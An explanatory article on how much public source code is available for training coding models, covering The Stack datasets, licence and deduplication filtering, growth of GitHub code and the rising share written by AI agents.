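# How much public source code there is for training coding models

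## What counts as usable public code

Coding models are language models that write, complete and repair computer programs. They learn mainly from source code that programmers have published online, most of it on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing software. There is no single figure for how much of this code exists, because the total depends heavily on what each count excludes.

Most of a model's learning happens in pre-training, the long first stage in which a training program adjusts the model to predict what comes next in a huge quantity of text. The program does this by changing numbers called parameters, and a mid-sized coding model has several billion of them. The text is split into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A token of code covers roughly three to four bytes, so a terabyte of code is roughly 250 to 330 billion tokens. The ratio depends on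 the set of tokens used. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding tokens that each stand for a run of spaces reduced the number needed for the same code by about 30%.

People measure how much public code exists because a model's performance depends on its training data, as well as on its size and the computation used to train it. A company with enough money can build a larger model and rent more computers, but the supply of public code is limited to what people have published.

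GitHub organises code into repositories, which are project folders that also keep a history of changes. A commit is a saved change to one or more files. A branch is a parallel version of the project, and new work goes into the default branch, usually named "main", unless someone chooses another. A fork is a personal copy of another user's repository. GitHub defines a public repository as one that anyone can view, which is a much weaker permission than the right to reuse its contents.

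### From public files to unique files

The first choice is whether to crawl GitHub or use the main alternative, Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code and its development history. The two overlap heavily. *Obtaining source code for training LLMs*, a 2024 post on the blog The Shape of Code, cites measurements from late 2021 in which over 95% of the archive's code had originated on GitHub. A GitHub crawl also has to start from an imperfect list of repositories. For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) took repository names from a public log of GitHub activity and could download only about 62% of them, partly because owners had since deleted repositories or made them private.

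The three datasets called The Stack are the largest open collections of code for training. BigCode, a research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, made the first two, and Hugging Face released the third in 2026.

Counting every fork, branch and past commit would multiply the total, mostly with near-identical text. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* therefore uses a single snapshot of each repository's default branch. Hugging Face downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars (bookmarks that users give to projects they like). This rule is sensible, but it excludes some original work, such as a little-noticed fork that its owner has turned into a different program.

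Many of the remaining files are useless for training because they are images, compiled programs or enormous data dumps. The size limit is a judgement call (1 MB in the first Stack, 5 MB in the third). Of the 43.9 billion file entries in the third crawl, Hugging Face never captured the contents of 13.5 billion, which were mostly binary or too large. Another 14.8 billion were readable as text, but the detection software did not recognise their language. This step therefore removes nearly two thirds of the entries before licences are checked.

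Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from each file's contents, and identical files produce identical hashes. Programmers often copy each other's files, and of the 51.76 billion files that Kocetkov and colleagues found, only slightly more than 10% were unique. But a single extra space changes the hash, as The Shape of Code points out, so two files that differ only in the notice at the top count as two unique files.

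### Permissive, copyleft and no-licence code

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows reuse with few conditions. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, also allows reuse but requires derived works to carry the same terms. If no licence can be found for a public file, its author keeps all rights by default, and nobody else may reproduce, distribute or build on the code, according to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*. However, users who publish on GitHub allow others to view and fork their repositories, and exceptions in copyright law may cover some uses without the author's permission, as GitHub explains in its guide to choosing a licence.

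Code with no licence is by far the most common kind. Kocetkov and colleagues scanned 137 million repositories and detected no licence in about 82% of them. MIT came next, with under 10%. When they kept only permissively licensed files, about a tenth of the data by volume was left. The Shape of Code puts repositories without a licence at around 50%, and copyleft at 20 to 25% of files. The 82% figure deserves more weight because the scan was so large, although it will include some repositories whose licence the software missed. The share of copyleft code is less certain. GPL-type licences account for less than 3% of repositories in the same scan, but a few large projects can hold many files, so both copyleft figures may be right.

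How a file's licence is classified depends on detection software as well as on the file's author. For the second Stack, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, used the licence recorded for the whole repository where one existed, but only about 3% of repositories had one. For the rest, they ran a detection tool over files with names like LICENSE or README and applied any licences it found to every file in the same folder and its subfolders. "No licence" in these datasets therefore means that a tool found none. A file counted as permissive only if all the licences detected for it were permissive.

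Which of these classes is usable depends partly on the law, which was unsettled when BigCode began. Kocetkov and colleagues describe two positions. One is that a model is a derived work of its training data, so the model and its output must comply with the licences. Advocates of copyleft have argued for this most strongly, but it would also apply to permissive code, since permissive licences usually require credit to the author. The other is that training falls under exceptions such as fair use in the United States, in which case the licence makes little difference and nearly all public code is available.

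The first version of BigCode's dataset, The Stack, contained only permissively licensed code. For the second, Lozhkov and colleagues added files with no licence but still excluded copyleft ones, because they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about training and because the volume of that code was fairly low. Hugging Face kept the same rule for the third version. Somewhat oddly, the rule excludes code that anyone may use under copyleft terms but includes code whose developers granted no licence at all. This is hard to defend as a reading of copyright law, and probably makes more sense as a judgement about who is likely to object.

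Even the set of licences counted as permissive has changed. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, the first release of the Stack accepted 18 licences, three of which turned out to be weak forms of copyleft, and the next accepted 193. Authors can also ask BigCode to remove their code, but this has barely affected the totals so far. Requests made before the training of StarCoder2, the model family built on the second Stack, removed 22,066 files from a dataset of hundreds of millions.

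### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Hashes cannot catch a file that someone copied and then edited slightly, so dataset builders measure how much files overlap, usually with Jaccard similarity. A program splits each file into overlapping runs of, say, five tokens, then divides the number of distinct runs that appear in both files by the number that appear in either. If two files have 100 distinct runs each and share 90, there are 110 distinct runs in all and the similarity is 90/110, or about 0.82. That pair would count as near-duplicates in the second and third Stacks, which use a threshold of 0.7, but both files would stay in the first Stack, which uses 0.85.

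Comparing full sets is slow, so MinHash replaces each set with a short signature. A hash function gives every run a random-looking number, and the program records the smallest number in each file. Two files have the same smallest number exactly when they share the lowest-numbered run across both files. Every run is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity. A single comparison is too little to estimate that chance, so the program uses 256 different numberings and keeps each file's smallest number from each one as its signature. The fraction of positions where two signatures agree estimates the Jaccard similarity, with a typical error of about 0.03 when the true value is 0.7.

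Five billion files form more than 10 quintillion pairs, far too many to check even with short signatures. *LSHBloom* (2024) describes the established solution, locality-sensitive hashing. The program splits each signature into bands and puts files with an identical band into the same bucket. Only files that share a bucket become candidate duplicates. With 32 bands of eight numbers each, two files with similarity 0.7 share at least one bucket with probability 1 − (1 − 0.7⁸)³², or about 85%. The probability falls to about 0.2% at similarity 0.3, but it is still 12% at 0.5, so some files that should count as different also become candidates. For the third Stack, Hugging Face checked the estimated similarity of each candidate pair to remove such false matches.

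The program then joins matching pairs into clusters and keeps one file from each. In the third Stack, this is the file from the repository with the most stars. A cluster can contain files with little in common, because file A may resemble B and B may resemble C without A resembling C. Keeping only A then discards code that is not in A. Kocetkov and colleagues guarded against this by ensuring that every file in a cluster resembled at least one file they kept. Even with this safeguard, near-duplicates made up 38.6% of their permissively licensed files and 53.7% of the volume.

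There is good evidence that duplicate material is mostly useless for training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reports that models trained on ordinary text without duplicates reproduced memorised passages ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better. Kocetkov and colleagues tested the effect in code by training models of 350 million parameters on different selections of Python files, with the same amount of training each time. They gave each model 100 attempts at each of 164 programming problems. The model trained on permissively licensed files solved 27.2% of the problems at least once, and removing near-duplicates from its data raised this to 37.0%. Allowing files under all licences, still without near-duplicates, raised it further to 44.0%. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact gaps may not carry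 over to large ones.

### Quality filters

The remaining files still contain a lot of text that nobody wrote by hand. Chen and colleagues removed files that looked machine-generated, files with an average line length over 100 characters or any line of 1,000 or more, and files with few letters or digits. Later datasets used these rules with small changes. Lozhkov and colleagues also removed files full of encoded data and web pages with very little visible text.

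Developers also remove some code at this stage for reasons unrelated to quality. The same team had about 480 GB of Java and 277 GB of JavaScript left after filtering, and reduced each to 200 GB so that these languages would not crowd out the others. A training subset is thus chosen to suit one kind of model, and its size can understate how much decent code its makers had.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a site has 1,000 public files. Removing the 200 in forks that nobody has starred leaves 800, and removing another 400 that are binary, oversized or in no known language leaves 400. Half of those are exact copies, so 200 unique files remain, of which 60 have a permissive licence, 120 have no licence and 20 have a copyleft licence. Near-duplicate removal then takes out 40% of the files in each licence group, and quality filters take out a quarter of the rest. Each file is 6,000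 bytes long, or 2,000 tokens at three bytes per token.

| | Permissive only | Permissive and no-licence | All licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique files | 60 | 180 | 200 |
| After near-duplicate removal | 36 | 108 | 120 |
| After quality filters | 27 | 81 | 90 |
| Tokens | 54,000 | 162,000 | 180,000 |

A cautious developer would count 54,000 usable tokens on the site, and one who ignores licences would count 180,000. Someone who counts all unique files and skips the last two steps would report 400,000. In this example, no-licence files matter far more than copyleft ones, because accepting them triples the total. The fork rule might change almost nothing, because most files in an untouched fork are exact copies that the next steps would have removed anyway.

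### Codex in 2021

Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, is an early reference point. Chen and colleagues collected its training data in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They kept only Python files under 1 MB, which came to 179 GB after they removed exact copies, and quality filters reduced this to 159 GB. They then trained models of up to 12 billion parameters for 100 billion tokens, a total that counts any repeated data each time it was used. At three to four bytes per token, 159 GB is only 40 to 53 billion tokens, so Codex probably went through the data about twice.

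Chen and colleagues did not describe removing near-duplicates and, as Kocetkov and colleagues noted, disclosed nothing about licences, so their 2020 figure of 179 GB is hard to compare with later ones. Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded GitHub between November 2021 and June 2022 and found 738 GB of unique Python files under any licence, including some files above Codex's size limit. After they kept only permissively licensed files and removed near-duplicates, 80 GB remained. The first total is about four times the 2020 figure and the second is less than half of it, so the apparent change in the supply of public Python depends on which files are counted.

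## What the large crawls found

The three versions of The Stack are the best public evidence on how much code is available for training, because their makers released both the data and the rules used to select it. The sizes rise steeply from version to version, but much of the increase comes from changes in those rules, and the token count for v2 is probably too low. Hugging Face's documentation for v3 compares the versions as follows.

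| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code collected up to | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Raw corpus | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After near-duplicate removal | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training subset | about 200 billion tokens | 2.0 TB, about 550 billion tokens | 15.9 TB, about 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Languages | 358 | 618 | 713 |

### The Stack v1: from 92 terabytes to three

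For v1, Kocetkov and colleagues stored 5.28 billion unique files, totalling 92.36 TB, from 137.36 million repositories. Limiting the collection to 30 popular languages left 29.6 TB, and the licence rule then cut this to the 3.1 TB they released, about 3% of the unique text they had stored.

The licence rule affected some languages much more than others. About half of the Rust code and 44% of the Go code had a permissive licence, but only 3% of the TypeScript did. HTML, JavaScript, Java and C together made up more than half of the remaining code.

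A later release covered 358 languages and a longer list of licences, which doubled the dataset to 6.4 TB. This figure includes near-duplicates, although the changelogs in BigCode's *Datasets* and *Dataset Card for The Stack* describe the 6 TB as near-deduplicated. *Datasets* also lists the main dataset as free of exact duplicates only, and BigCode's separate card for the near-deduplicated version gives smaller sizes of 1.5 TB, 3 TB and 2.7 TB for the three successive releases. The first of these matches the 1.45 TB that Kocetkov and colleagues measured after removing near-duplicates, which supports the separate card's account.

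Training on those near-duplicates lowers a model's scores. In the tests with 350-million-parameter models described earlier, the model trained on permissively licensed Python without near-duplicates matched Codex and CodeGen, two earlier models of similar size, which solved 36.3% and 35.2% of the problems. It also matched a model trained on Python under all licences with the near-duplicates left in, which solved 36.7%. On MBPP, a second test with 500 short Python problems, removing near-duplicates raised the score from 45.0% to 54.7% for permissively licensed code and from 53.6% to 61.0% for code under all licences.

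Using only permissive code lowered scores by about six or seven percentage points in both tests, once near-duplicates were removed. Some of this gap may come from repetition. Each model trained on 236 billion tokens, but the near-deduplicated permissive files came to only 80 GB, so training must have passed through them at least nine times. Kocetkov and colleagues later found that some training files contained test problems, but removing those files changed the results very little.

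BigCode trained its StarCoder models on a smaller selection from v1. This selection contains 783 GB of code in 86 languages, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model that reused it. Issues (discussions of bugs and requests), notebooks and commits add 99 GB, for a total of about 250 billion tokens. The code alone would be roughly 220 billion tokens, close to the table's figure of about 200 billion.

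### What the "900 billion tokens" in v2 include

For v2, Lozhkov and colleagues worked from a September 2023 copy of Software Heritage's records. They took the latest archived state of each GitHub repository's main branch and downloaded every file under 10 MB in compressed form. The result was ten times the size of v1, but most of the added code probably already existed in 2022, when Kocetkov and colleagues stored 92 TB before applying their language and licence rules. The main change was that Lozhkov and colleagues accepted files with no licence.

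Near-duplicate removal halved the 67.5 TB, and the later filters removed more than 90% of what was left. Much of what the filters removed was markup and data. HTML took up 2.4 TB after near-duplicate removal, but only 99 GB of it reached the training data. The team also cut data formats such as JSON and XML to 8 GB.

The largest StarCoder2 model was trained on 913 billion unique tokens. The often-quoted figure of 900 billion refers to this total, of which 775 billion came from source files in repositories. The other 138 billion, or 15%, included 33 billion from notebooks, 30 billion from scientific papers, 20 billion from pull requests (proposed changes and the discussion around them), and smaller amounts from Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and mathematical web pages.

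This still doesn't agree with the 550 billion tokens that Hugging Face now gives for v2, probably because v2 has two training subsets. The full one covers 619 languages and has 775 billion tokens. The smaller one covers 17 widely used languages, plus documentation and configuration files, and has 525.5 billion. The 550 billion is probably this smaller count, rounded. File sizes support this explanation. In a thread that shawn0wang started on Hugging Face's site, a user calculates from the published language statistics that the full subset is about 2.39 TB. That would be 3.1 bytes per token for 775 billion tokens, close to the 3.2 bytes in v3. Since v3 covers 713 languages, it is fairer to compare it with the full v2 subset's 775 billion tokens.

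### The Stack v3

Hugging Face went back to crawling GitHub directly for v3. It combined every repository named in GH Archive, the public log of GitHub activity, with every GitHub repository in a May 2025 list from Software Heritage. The crawl finished on 7 August 2025, and the dataset came out in July 2026. Hugging Face counts 224 million repositories. The dataset leaves out the contents of 28.3 billion files but lists their locations.

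To produce the training subset, Hugging Face applied the licence, fork and size rules described earlier, plus several rules aimed at markup and data. An HTML file had to contain at least 100 characters of visible text, making up at least 20% of the file. Files in several data and configuration formats could have no more than 512 lines. Hugging Face also capped the total volume of XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript, each separately. The resulting subset contains code from 173 million repositories.

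Removing near-duplicates reduced the volume of v3 by only 13%, compared with 52% for v2 and 54% for v1. Part of the difference is due to a bug that had made v2 discard more files than intended. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the v3 team found the bug but doesn't give the number of files affected. Hugging Face also added a check for false matches, which spares some files, although it now compares files across languages, which should catch more near-duplicates.

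In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) ran the file-comparison code from v2 on 1.28 GB of files from 31 repositories. The code removed 15.6% of the bytes, close to the 16.5% that a separate BigCode script removed, so it seems to work normally on a small sample. But Chopra could not run the complete v2 job, so this test would have missed a fault in a later step or one that appears only at full scale.

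The bug in v2 cannot explain why v1 also lost more than half its volume. The v3 settings are, if anything, stricter than v1's. Chopra notes that BigCode removed a further 16 to 20% of files when it switched from the v1 settings to those used for v2 and v3. The raw corpora contain different mixes of files, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, v3 may contain many near-duplicates, and its 4.9 trillion tokens may overstate the amount of distinct code.

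### Why v3 has nine times as many tokens as v2

The number of training tokens is the product of four things: the size of the raw corpus, the share that survives near-duplicate removal, the share of the remainder that survives the later filters, and the number of tokens per byte. Using Hugging Face's figures for both versions, the rise breaks down like this:

| | v2 | v3 | v3 divided by v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
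| Raw corpus | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB | 1.68 |
| Share left after near-duplicate removal | 47.6% | 87.3% | 1.84 |
| Share of that left after later filters | 6.2% | 16.0% | 2.57 |
| Tokens per byte | 0.275 | 0.308 | 1.12 |
| Training tokens | 0.55 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 8.9 |

Only the first row mainly measures new code. The 2025 crawl would have produced about 0.93 trillion training tokens at v2's survival rates and tokens per byte, and v2's raw corpus would have produced about 2.9 trillion at v3's. So by v3's standards, GitHub already held several trillion tokens of usable code in 2023, and the 2024 dataset captured only a fraction of them.

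Because the factors multiply, the share of the rise attributed to new code depends on which change is calculated first. Logarithms avoid this problem by turning multiplication into addition. On a log scale, new code (growth in the raw corpus) accounts for about 24% of the rise, and changes in method (the other three rows) account for about 76%.

This split is approximate. Hugging Face used a different source, a different size limit and a new rule for forks, so the raw corpus also reflects some changes of method. The survival rates could also have changed because the code changed. But the conclusion still holds even if v2's training subset had 775 billion tokens. The total rise is then 6.3 times instead of 8.9, and growth in the raw corpus explains about 28% of it.

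The largest factor, 2.57, is the hardest to explain, because Hugging Face says it made only minor adjustments to the quality filters. The volume limits may be responsible. For example, Lozhkov and colleagues limited the volume of Java, but Hugging Face lists no limit for it. A chart in *Fresh Data for Coding Models* highlights growth in C++ and HTML, so some of the additional tokens are probably web pages rather than programs.

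### Licence errors and opt-outs

Automated licence detection makes mistakes, and copying files between repositories makes them worse. In v1, a file counted as permissive if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. If a developer wrongly copied a GPL file into an MIT project, the file could therefore end up in the dataset.

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for such cases in v2. They used World of Code, a research collection covering the version histories of nearly all public projects, to find where each of the 583 million files in the full training subset first appeared. About 90 million had appeared in more than one project, and BigCode had recorded a project other than the original for two thirds of these. The original project's licence differed from BigCode's label for 22 million files.

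Most of these 22 million involve a mix-up between a permissive licence and no licence, both of which v2 accepts. The more serious cases are about 2.9 million files that originated in projects with restrictive licences. They make up only 0.5% of the subset, so they hardly affect the total, but they matter to a company that has promised to avoid copyleft code. The true number could be higher, because the method finds only exact copies, or lower, because individual files sometimes have a different licence from their project.

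Opt-outs have had even less effect on the totals, although developers can check for their code with a search tool called "Am I in The Stack?". Before training StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations that had opted out. Hugging Face also accepts opt-out requests for v3 and removes the repositories before each patch release.

### Other counts

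Derek Jones, who writes The Shape of Code, made a rough estimate of 10 trillion tokens for the whole of Software Heritage. The archive had 16 billion files in July 2023, and Jones assumed 64 lines per file and ten tokens per line.

Jones thought ten tokens per line was probably too many. But the files in the full v2 training subset average about 1,330 tokens, twice as many as Jones assumed, so the estimate could just as easily be too low. The archive has grown since then. Chopra cites 30.2 billion distinct files, which would mean about 19 trillion tokens on the same assumptions.

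Jones's count is consistent with the 4.9 trillion tokens in v3, because it includes old versions, near-duplicates and copyleft code. A fairer comparison is with the raw v3 corpus, which would be about 35 trillion tokens if it had as many bytes per token as its training subset. That total includes a lot of markup and data that nobody would want to train on in full.

Other open collections are smaller or overlap with The Stack. OpenCoder, a family of open coding models, has a corpus of self-contained algorithmic code filtered from The Stack v2, so adding it to The Stack would count the same files twice. *OctoLong* (2026), a paper on training models with long stretches of code, uses 2.83 million samples from that corpus, 181,596 samples of scientific code from GitHub, and 1.88 million samples from CraneCode. CraneCode is synthetic, so it doesn't add to the amount of code that people have published.

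### What the crawls miss

Copyleft code is the most obvious omission. If it makes up 20 to 25% of files on GitHub, as Jones suggests, and filtering removes the same share of it as of other code, including it would add 1.2 to 1.6 trillion tokens to v3. This estimate is probably too high, given how few repositories have a GPL-type licence.

Code on other hosts probably matters less. The v3 crawl covered only GitHub, but nearly all the code in Software Heritage also came from GitHub.

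Project histories contain much more code than the current versions alone, but most of it appears to be repetition. World of Code contains over 26 billion file versions, about 45 times as many as the full v2 training subset. Chopra measured repetition in project histories using a random sample of 306 active public repositories. The history of a typical one held the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code, and in a separate group of 25 mature projects the figure was 89. Removing exact duplicates didn't help, because each version differs slightly from the last. When Chopra ran BigCode's near-duplicate script across the versions, only about two copies' worth remained.

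Version history might therefore double the stock of distinct code in active projects but would add much less elsewhere. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that developers had never modified 58% of the files in v2 after creating them. Past changes can still help teach a model how programmers edit code, and some model developers already train on them. Seed-Coder used about 100 billion tokens of commit data, according to Chopra.

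The crawls contain no private code. *CIDR* (2026), which introduces a dataset of industrial source code, notes that earlier open datasets drew only on public repositories. A company can train on its own private code or on code licensed from others, but a public crawl cannot show how much of this code exists.

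## How fast public code is growing, and who writes it

The latest large crawl of public code ended in August 2025, so the amount that exists today depends on how quickly people and AI tools have added to it since. Public code was growing by roughly 30% a year up to that date. GitHub activity has grown much faster since then, and AI agents now account for a large share of it, but activity is a poor measure of how much code there is.

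### GitHub's activity figures

GitHub's yearly statistics report, *Octoverse* (2025), covers the 12 months to 31 August 2025. It reports 630 million repositories, 121 million of them new that year. About 63% of the total, or 395 million, were public. Hugging Face's crawl for The Stack v3 finished in August 2025 with only 224 million repositories, probably partly because of its rule on forks.

Private repositories received 4.97 billion contributions that year, or 81.5% of the total, and public ones received 1.12 billion. GitHub's count includes comments, bug reports and reviews as well as code.

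The 2025 figures for growth in public repositories don't agree. A graphic shows an increase of 72 million, but the text gives growth of 19%, which would be about 63 million. The lower number is more plausible, because adding it to the increase of 58 million in private repositories equals the overall increase of 121 million that GitHub reports.

In the year to 30 September 2026, GitHub logged 34.3 billion commits and 17.9 billion pushes (uploads of one or more commits), according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives 12.9 billion commits for the year before, so commits rose 2.7-fold. Contributions to public projects more than doubled to 2.5 billion.

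Much of the increase came late in the year. In August, Campbell (2026) reported in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* that the new peak in traffic had contributed to an outage. September had 7.38 billion commits, over a fifth of the year's total.

The commit counts in GitHub's 2025 and 2026 reports are not comparable. The 2025 report gives 986 million commits for the year, while the 2026 report gives 12.9 billion for nearly the same period. Comparing 986 million with the 2026 report's 34.3 billion would wrongly suggest that commits had risen 35-fold.

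The mismatch likely has several causes. The 986 million appear to be pushes, since the number equals 12 times the monthly average of 82.19 million pushes, and GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses both words for it. The 2025 report also covers only public activity unless it specifies otherwise, while the 2026 totals generally include private repositories. For the 2025 report, GitHub also filtered out automated accounts where it could identify them. For the report with the 2026 totals, GitHub recalculated the 2024 and 2025 push counts with matching definitions, so comparisons within that report should be sound.

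### Why activity is not stock

Even a consistent count of commits would be a poor measure of the amount of public code. Most of the activity is private, and a commit may edit, copy or delete code instead of adding any. If an agent creates a file and then revises it 30 times, GitHub can record 31 commits, but a crawl of the current code finds one file.

Counting the files in every commit would be no better, because unchanged files recur from one commit to the next. In *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019), Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli randomly sampled about one million distinct files from Software Heritage. Over 100,000 of them appeared in more than 100 commits each, and thousands appeared in more than 100,000 commits each.

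Storage growth is also a misleading measure of how fast public code is growing. GitHub added 160 petabytes in 2026 to cope with AI-generated code, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* (2026). That is about 1,400 times the size of v3's raw corpus, so most of the new space must be for something other than distinct public source files, such as private projects, old versions and backups.

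The 2.5 billion public contributions are the most relevant of these figures to training, but they include comments and small edits. They suggest that people and agents are adding public code faster than before, but don't show how much faster.

### A growth rate from the crawls

The Stack's raw corpus, a direct measure of crawled code, grew from 67.5 TB in September 2023 to 113.7 TB in August 2025, a factor of 1.68 in 23 months. That is about 31% a year (1.68^(12/23) ≈ 1.31), which would double the corpus in about two and a half years.

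This estimate is rough because v2 came from Software Heritage's archive, which lags behind GitHub. Any code the archive had not yet collected in 2023 makes the later growth look too fast. But v2 also accepted larger files than v3, which makes growth look too slow. If the archive was missing 10% of the code, for example, the true rate was about 24% a year. If v2 would have been 10% smaller under v3's size limit, the rate was about 39%.

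Rousseau and colleagues measured growth over a much longer period. They used a February 2018 copy of Software Heritage, which held about 4 billion distinct files, and dated each file by the earliest commit that contained it. They counted a file as original only if its exact contents had not appeared earlier in the archive.

From 1999, when the code host SourceForge opened, the number of new original files closely followed an exponential curve, proportional to e^(0.37t), where t is time in years. This is growth of about 45% a year, or a doubling every 22 months. New original commits grew in proportion to e^(0.27t), which is about 31% a year, or a doubling about every 30 months. These curves describe additions, but when additions grow exponentially for long enough, the total grows at the same rate.

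*The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) repeats both doubling times, but the archive has grown more slowly since 2018. It grew about 29% a year, from 4 billion files in 2018 to 16 billion in July 2023, the figure Derek Jones used for the token estimate described earlier. Growth of 45% a year would have brought it to nearly 30 billion by then. At 29%, it would have reached 30.2 billion, the figure Chopra cites, around the start of 2026.

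The slowdown could mean that people were publishing original files more slowly than the old trend implied, or that the archive was falling further behind. Either way, 45% is probably too high a rate to apply to training data, because an edited file counts as a new original in the archive but only replaces the old version in a crawl of current code.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
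|---|---|---|---|
| Original files in Software Heritage | 1999 to 2018 | 45% | 22 months |
| Original commits in Software Heritage | 1999 to 2018 | 31% | 30 months |
| All distinct files in Software Heritage | February 2018 to July 2023 | 29% | 32 months |
| Raw corpus of The Stack, v2 to v3 | September 2023 to August 2025 | 31% | 31 months |
| Public repositories on GitHub | year to August 2025 | 19% | 48 months |

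The two middle estimates are close enough that 30% is a reasonable growth rate for the years up to 2025, although both depend partly on how well Software Heritage kept up with GitHub. The number of repositories grew more slowly than the number of bytes, possibly because the average project was getting larger. None of these periods includes the surge of 2026, so the current rate could be well above 30%.

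### How much of the new code AI writes

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, have become major contributors to GitHub within a year. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. They drafted 110 million pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect and, Rojas reports, describes the result as a minimum.

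The true share is probably well above this minimum. If 110 million is at least 40% of September's pull requests, there were up to 275 million in all. The same calculation gives a total of about 108 million for March. Pull requests without a detected agent therefore rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million in six months. People are unlikely to have nearly doubled their unaided output in that time, so AI was probably involved in many of these too.

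However, the 40% share of pull requests doesn't measure how much public code agents write. EconoTimes notes that GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories. A person may rewrite or reject an agent's pull request, and many small projects never use pull requests. Agents' pull requests may also differ in size, since 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests.

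In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated AI use from the code itself, by training a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. Their human examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable coding models existed. To make matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from that description. On functions it had not seen, the classifier had an AUC of 0.964, meaning that it would rate a random AI function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one about 96% of the time.

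They then applied it to 31 million functions from 80 million commits, covering all identified US developers and samples from five other countries. The estimated AI-written share at the end of 2024 was:

| Country | Share of new or substantially changed Python functions |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

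These figures are a better guide to training data than the pull-request share, but they cover only one language and end before agents became common. The estimate for China may also be inaccurate because many developers there use another host, Gitee. New users relied on AI more than experienced ones. In the US, the AI share was 41% for people who had just joined GitHub and 28% for the most experienced.

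Daniotti and colleagues compared the same developers at different levels of AI use and estimated that moving to 30% AI-written code raised their commits by only 2.4%. This suggests that AI mostly replaced code that US developers would have written themselves, rather than adding 30% to their output. If the amount of code also rose by 2.4%, developers who would have written 100 lines without AI produced 102.4 lines with it. They wrote 70% of those themselves, or about 72 lines, which is 28% less than they would have written without AI.

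The size of that drop is uncertain. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of AI from other changes in a developer's work, and commits are an imperfect measure of output. Field experiments that Daniotti and colleagues cite found a larger increase in commits, about 13.6%. Even with that increase, human-written code would have fallen by about 20%. In 2024, AI seems to have replaced far more human-written public code than it added to the total.

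By 2026, agents may have changed this by creating projects that nobody would otherwise have started. Among repositories created that year, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. GitHub treats this only as a correlation, since people with ambitious projects may be more likely to set up an agent.

### What is left of the human-written stock

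The Stack v3 is mostly human-written. About 41% of its raw corpus, by volume, is growth since September 2023. If AI wrote 20 to 30% of that growth, and the training subset has the same mix, AI-written code makes up 8 to 12% of v3, or 0.4 to 0.6 trillion of its 4.9 trillion tokens. Even if AI wrote half of the growth, about 3.9 trillion tokens would be human-written. These figures exclude AI-written code from before September 2023 and later AI edits to older files, so the human share may be somewhat lower.

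The next crawl could be much larger but contain little more human-written code. At 31% growth, v3's stock would have gained about 1.2 trillion tokens in the year to August 2025. As an illustration, suppose that people wrote 0.8 trillion of these and the same amount the following year, while the total volume of new code doubled, roughly in line with public contributions. AI would then have written nearly two thirds of the new code in that second year. The whole stock would have grown by almost half, but the human-written part by less than a fifth.

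Existing filters would do little to separate AI-written code from human-written code, because AI-written code is usually formatted the same way and may not closely match any other file.

AI-written code can be good training data, since developers often test and correct it before publishing it. It may also be fairly varied, as Daniotti and colleagues found that developers who used more AI tried slightly more new libraries and combinations of libraries. But the models that wrote it had learned largely from the same public code, so a new model would probably learn less from a trillion tokens of their output than from a trillion tokens of independent human work. Training on it could also pass on the older models' mistakes, particularly where nobody reviewed the code.

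A developer who wants only human-written code can select it by date. In the US data, the AI-written share was about zero in 2020, so files from before 2021 are a fairly safe choice. Commit dates are sometimes wrong. Rousseau and colleagues found that 0.75% of their dataset was dated 1 January 1970, a common default in computing. But Software Heritage also records when it visited each repository, so an archived copy from 2020 shows that the code existed by then. If the stock had already been growing by 31% a year, roughly 28% of v3, or about 1.4 trillion tokens, would date from before 2021. That amount can grow only if someone publishes or recovers old code.

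## Whether the stock limits coding models

Public code is already scarce for training a very large model on code alone. This scarcity limits general-purpose models much less, because their developers can add ordinary text, generated code and practice on programming tasks. The evidence comes mostly from forecasts and experiments with small models, so the exact limit is unknown.

### Epoch AI's forecasts

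Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has made the best-known forecasts of when training data will run out. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, including public code on GitHub. They expected developers to use all of it before 2026.

One estimate for GitHub was between 320 billion and 4.2 trillion words. At Epoch's rate for English of 0.8 words per token, that is 0.4 to 5.3 trillion tokens, so the 4.9 trillion in The Stack v3 is near the top of the range. The conversion is rough because code has no clear equivalent of a word.

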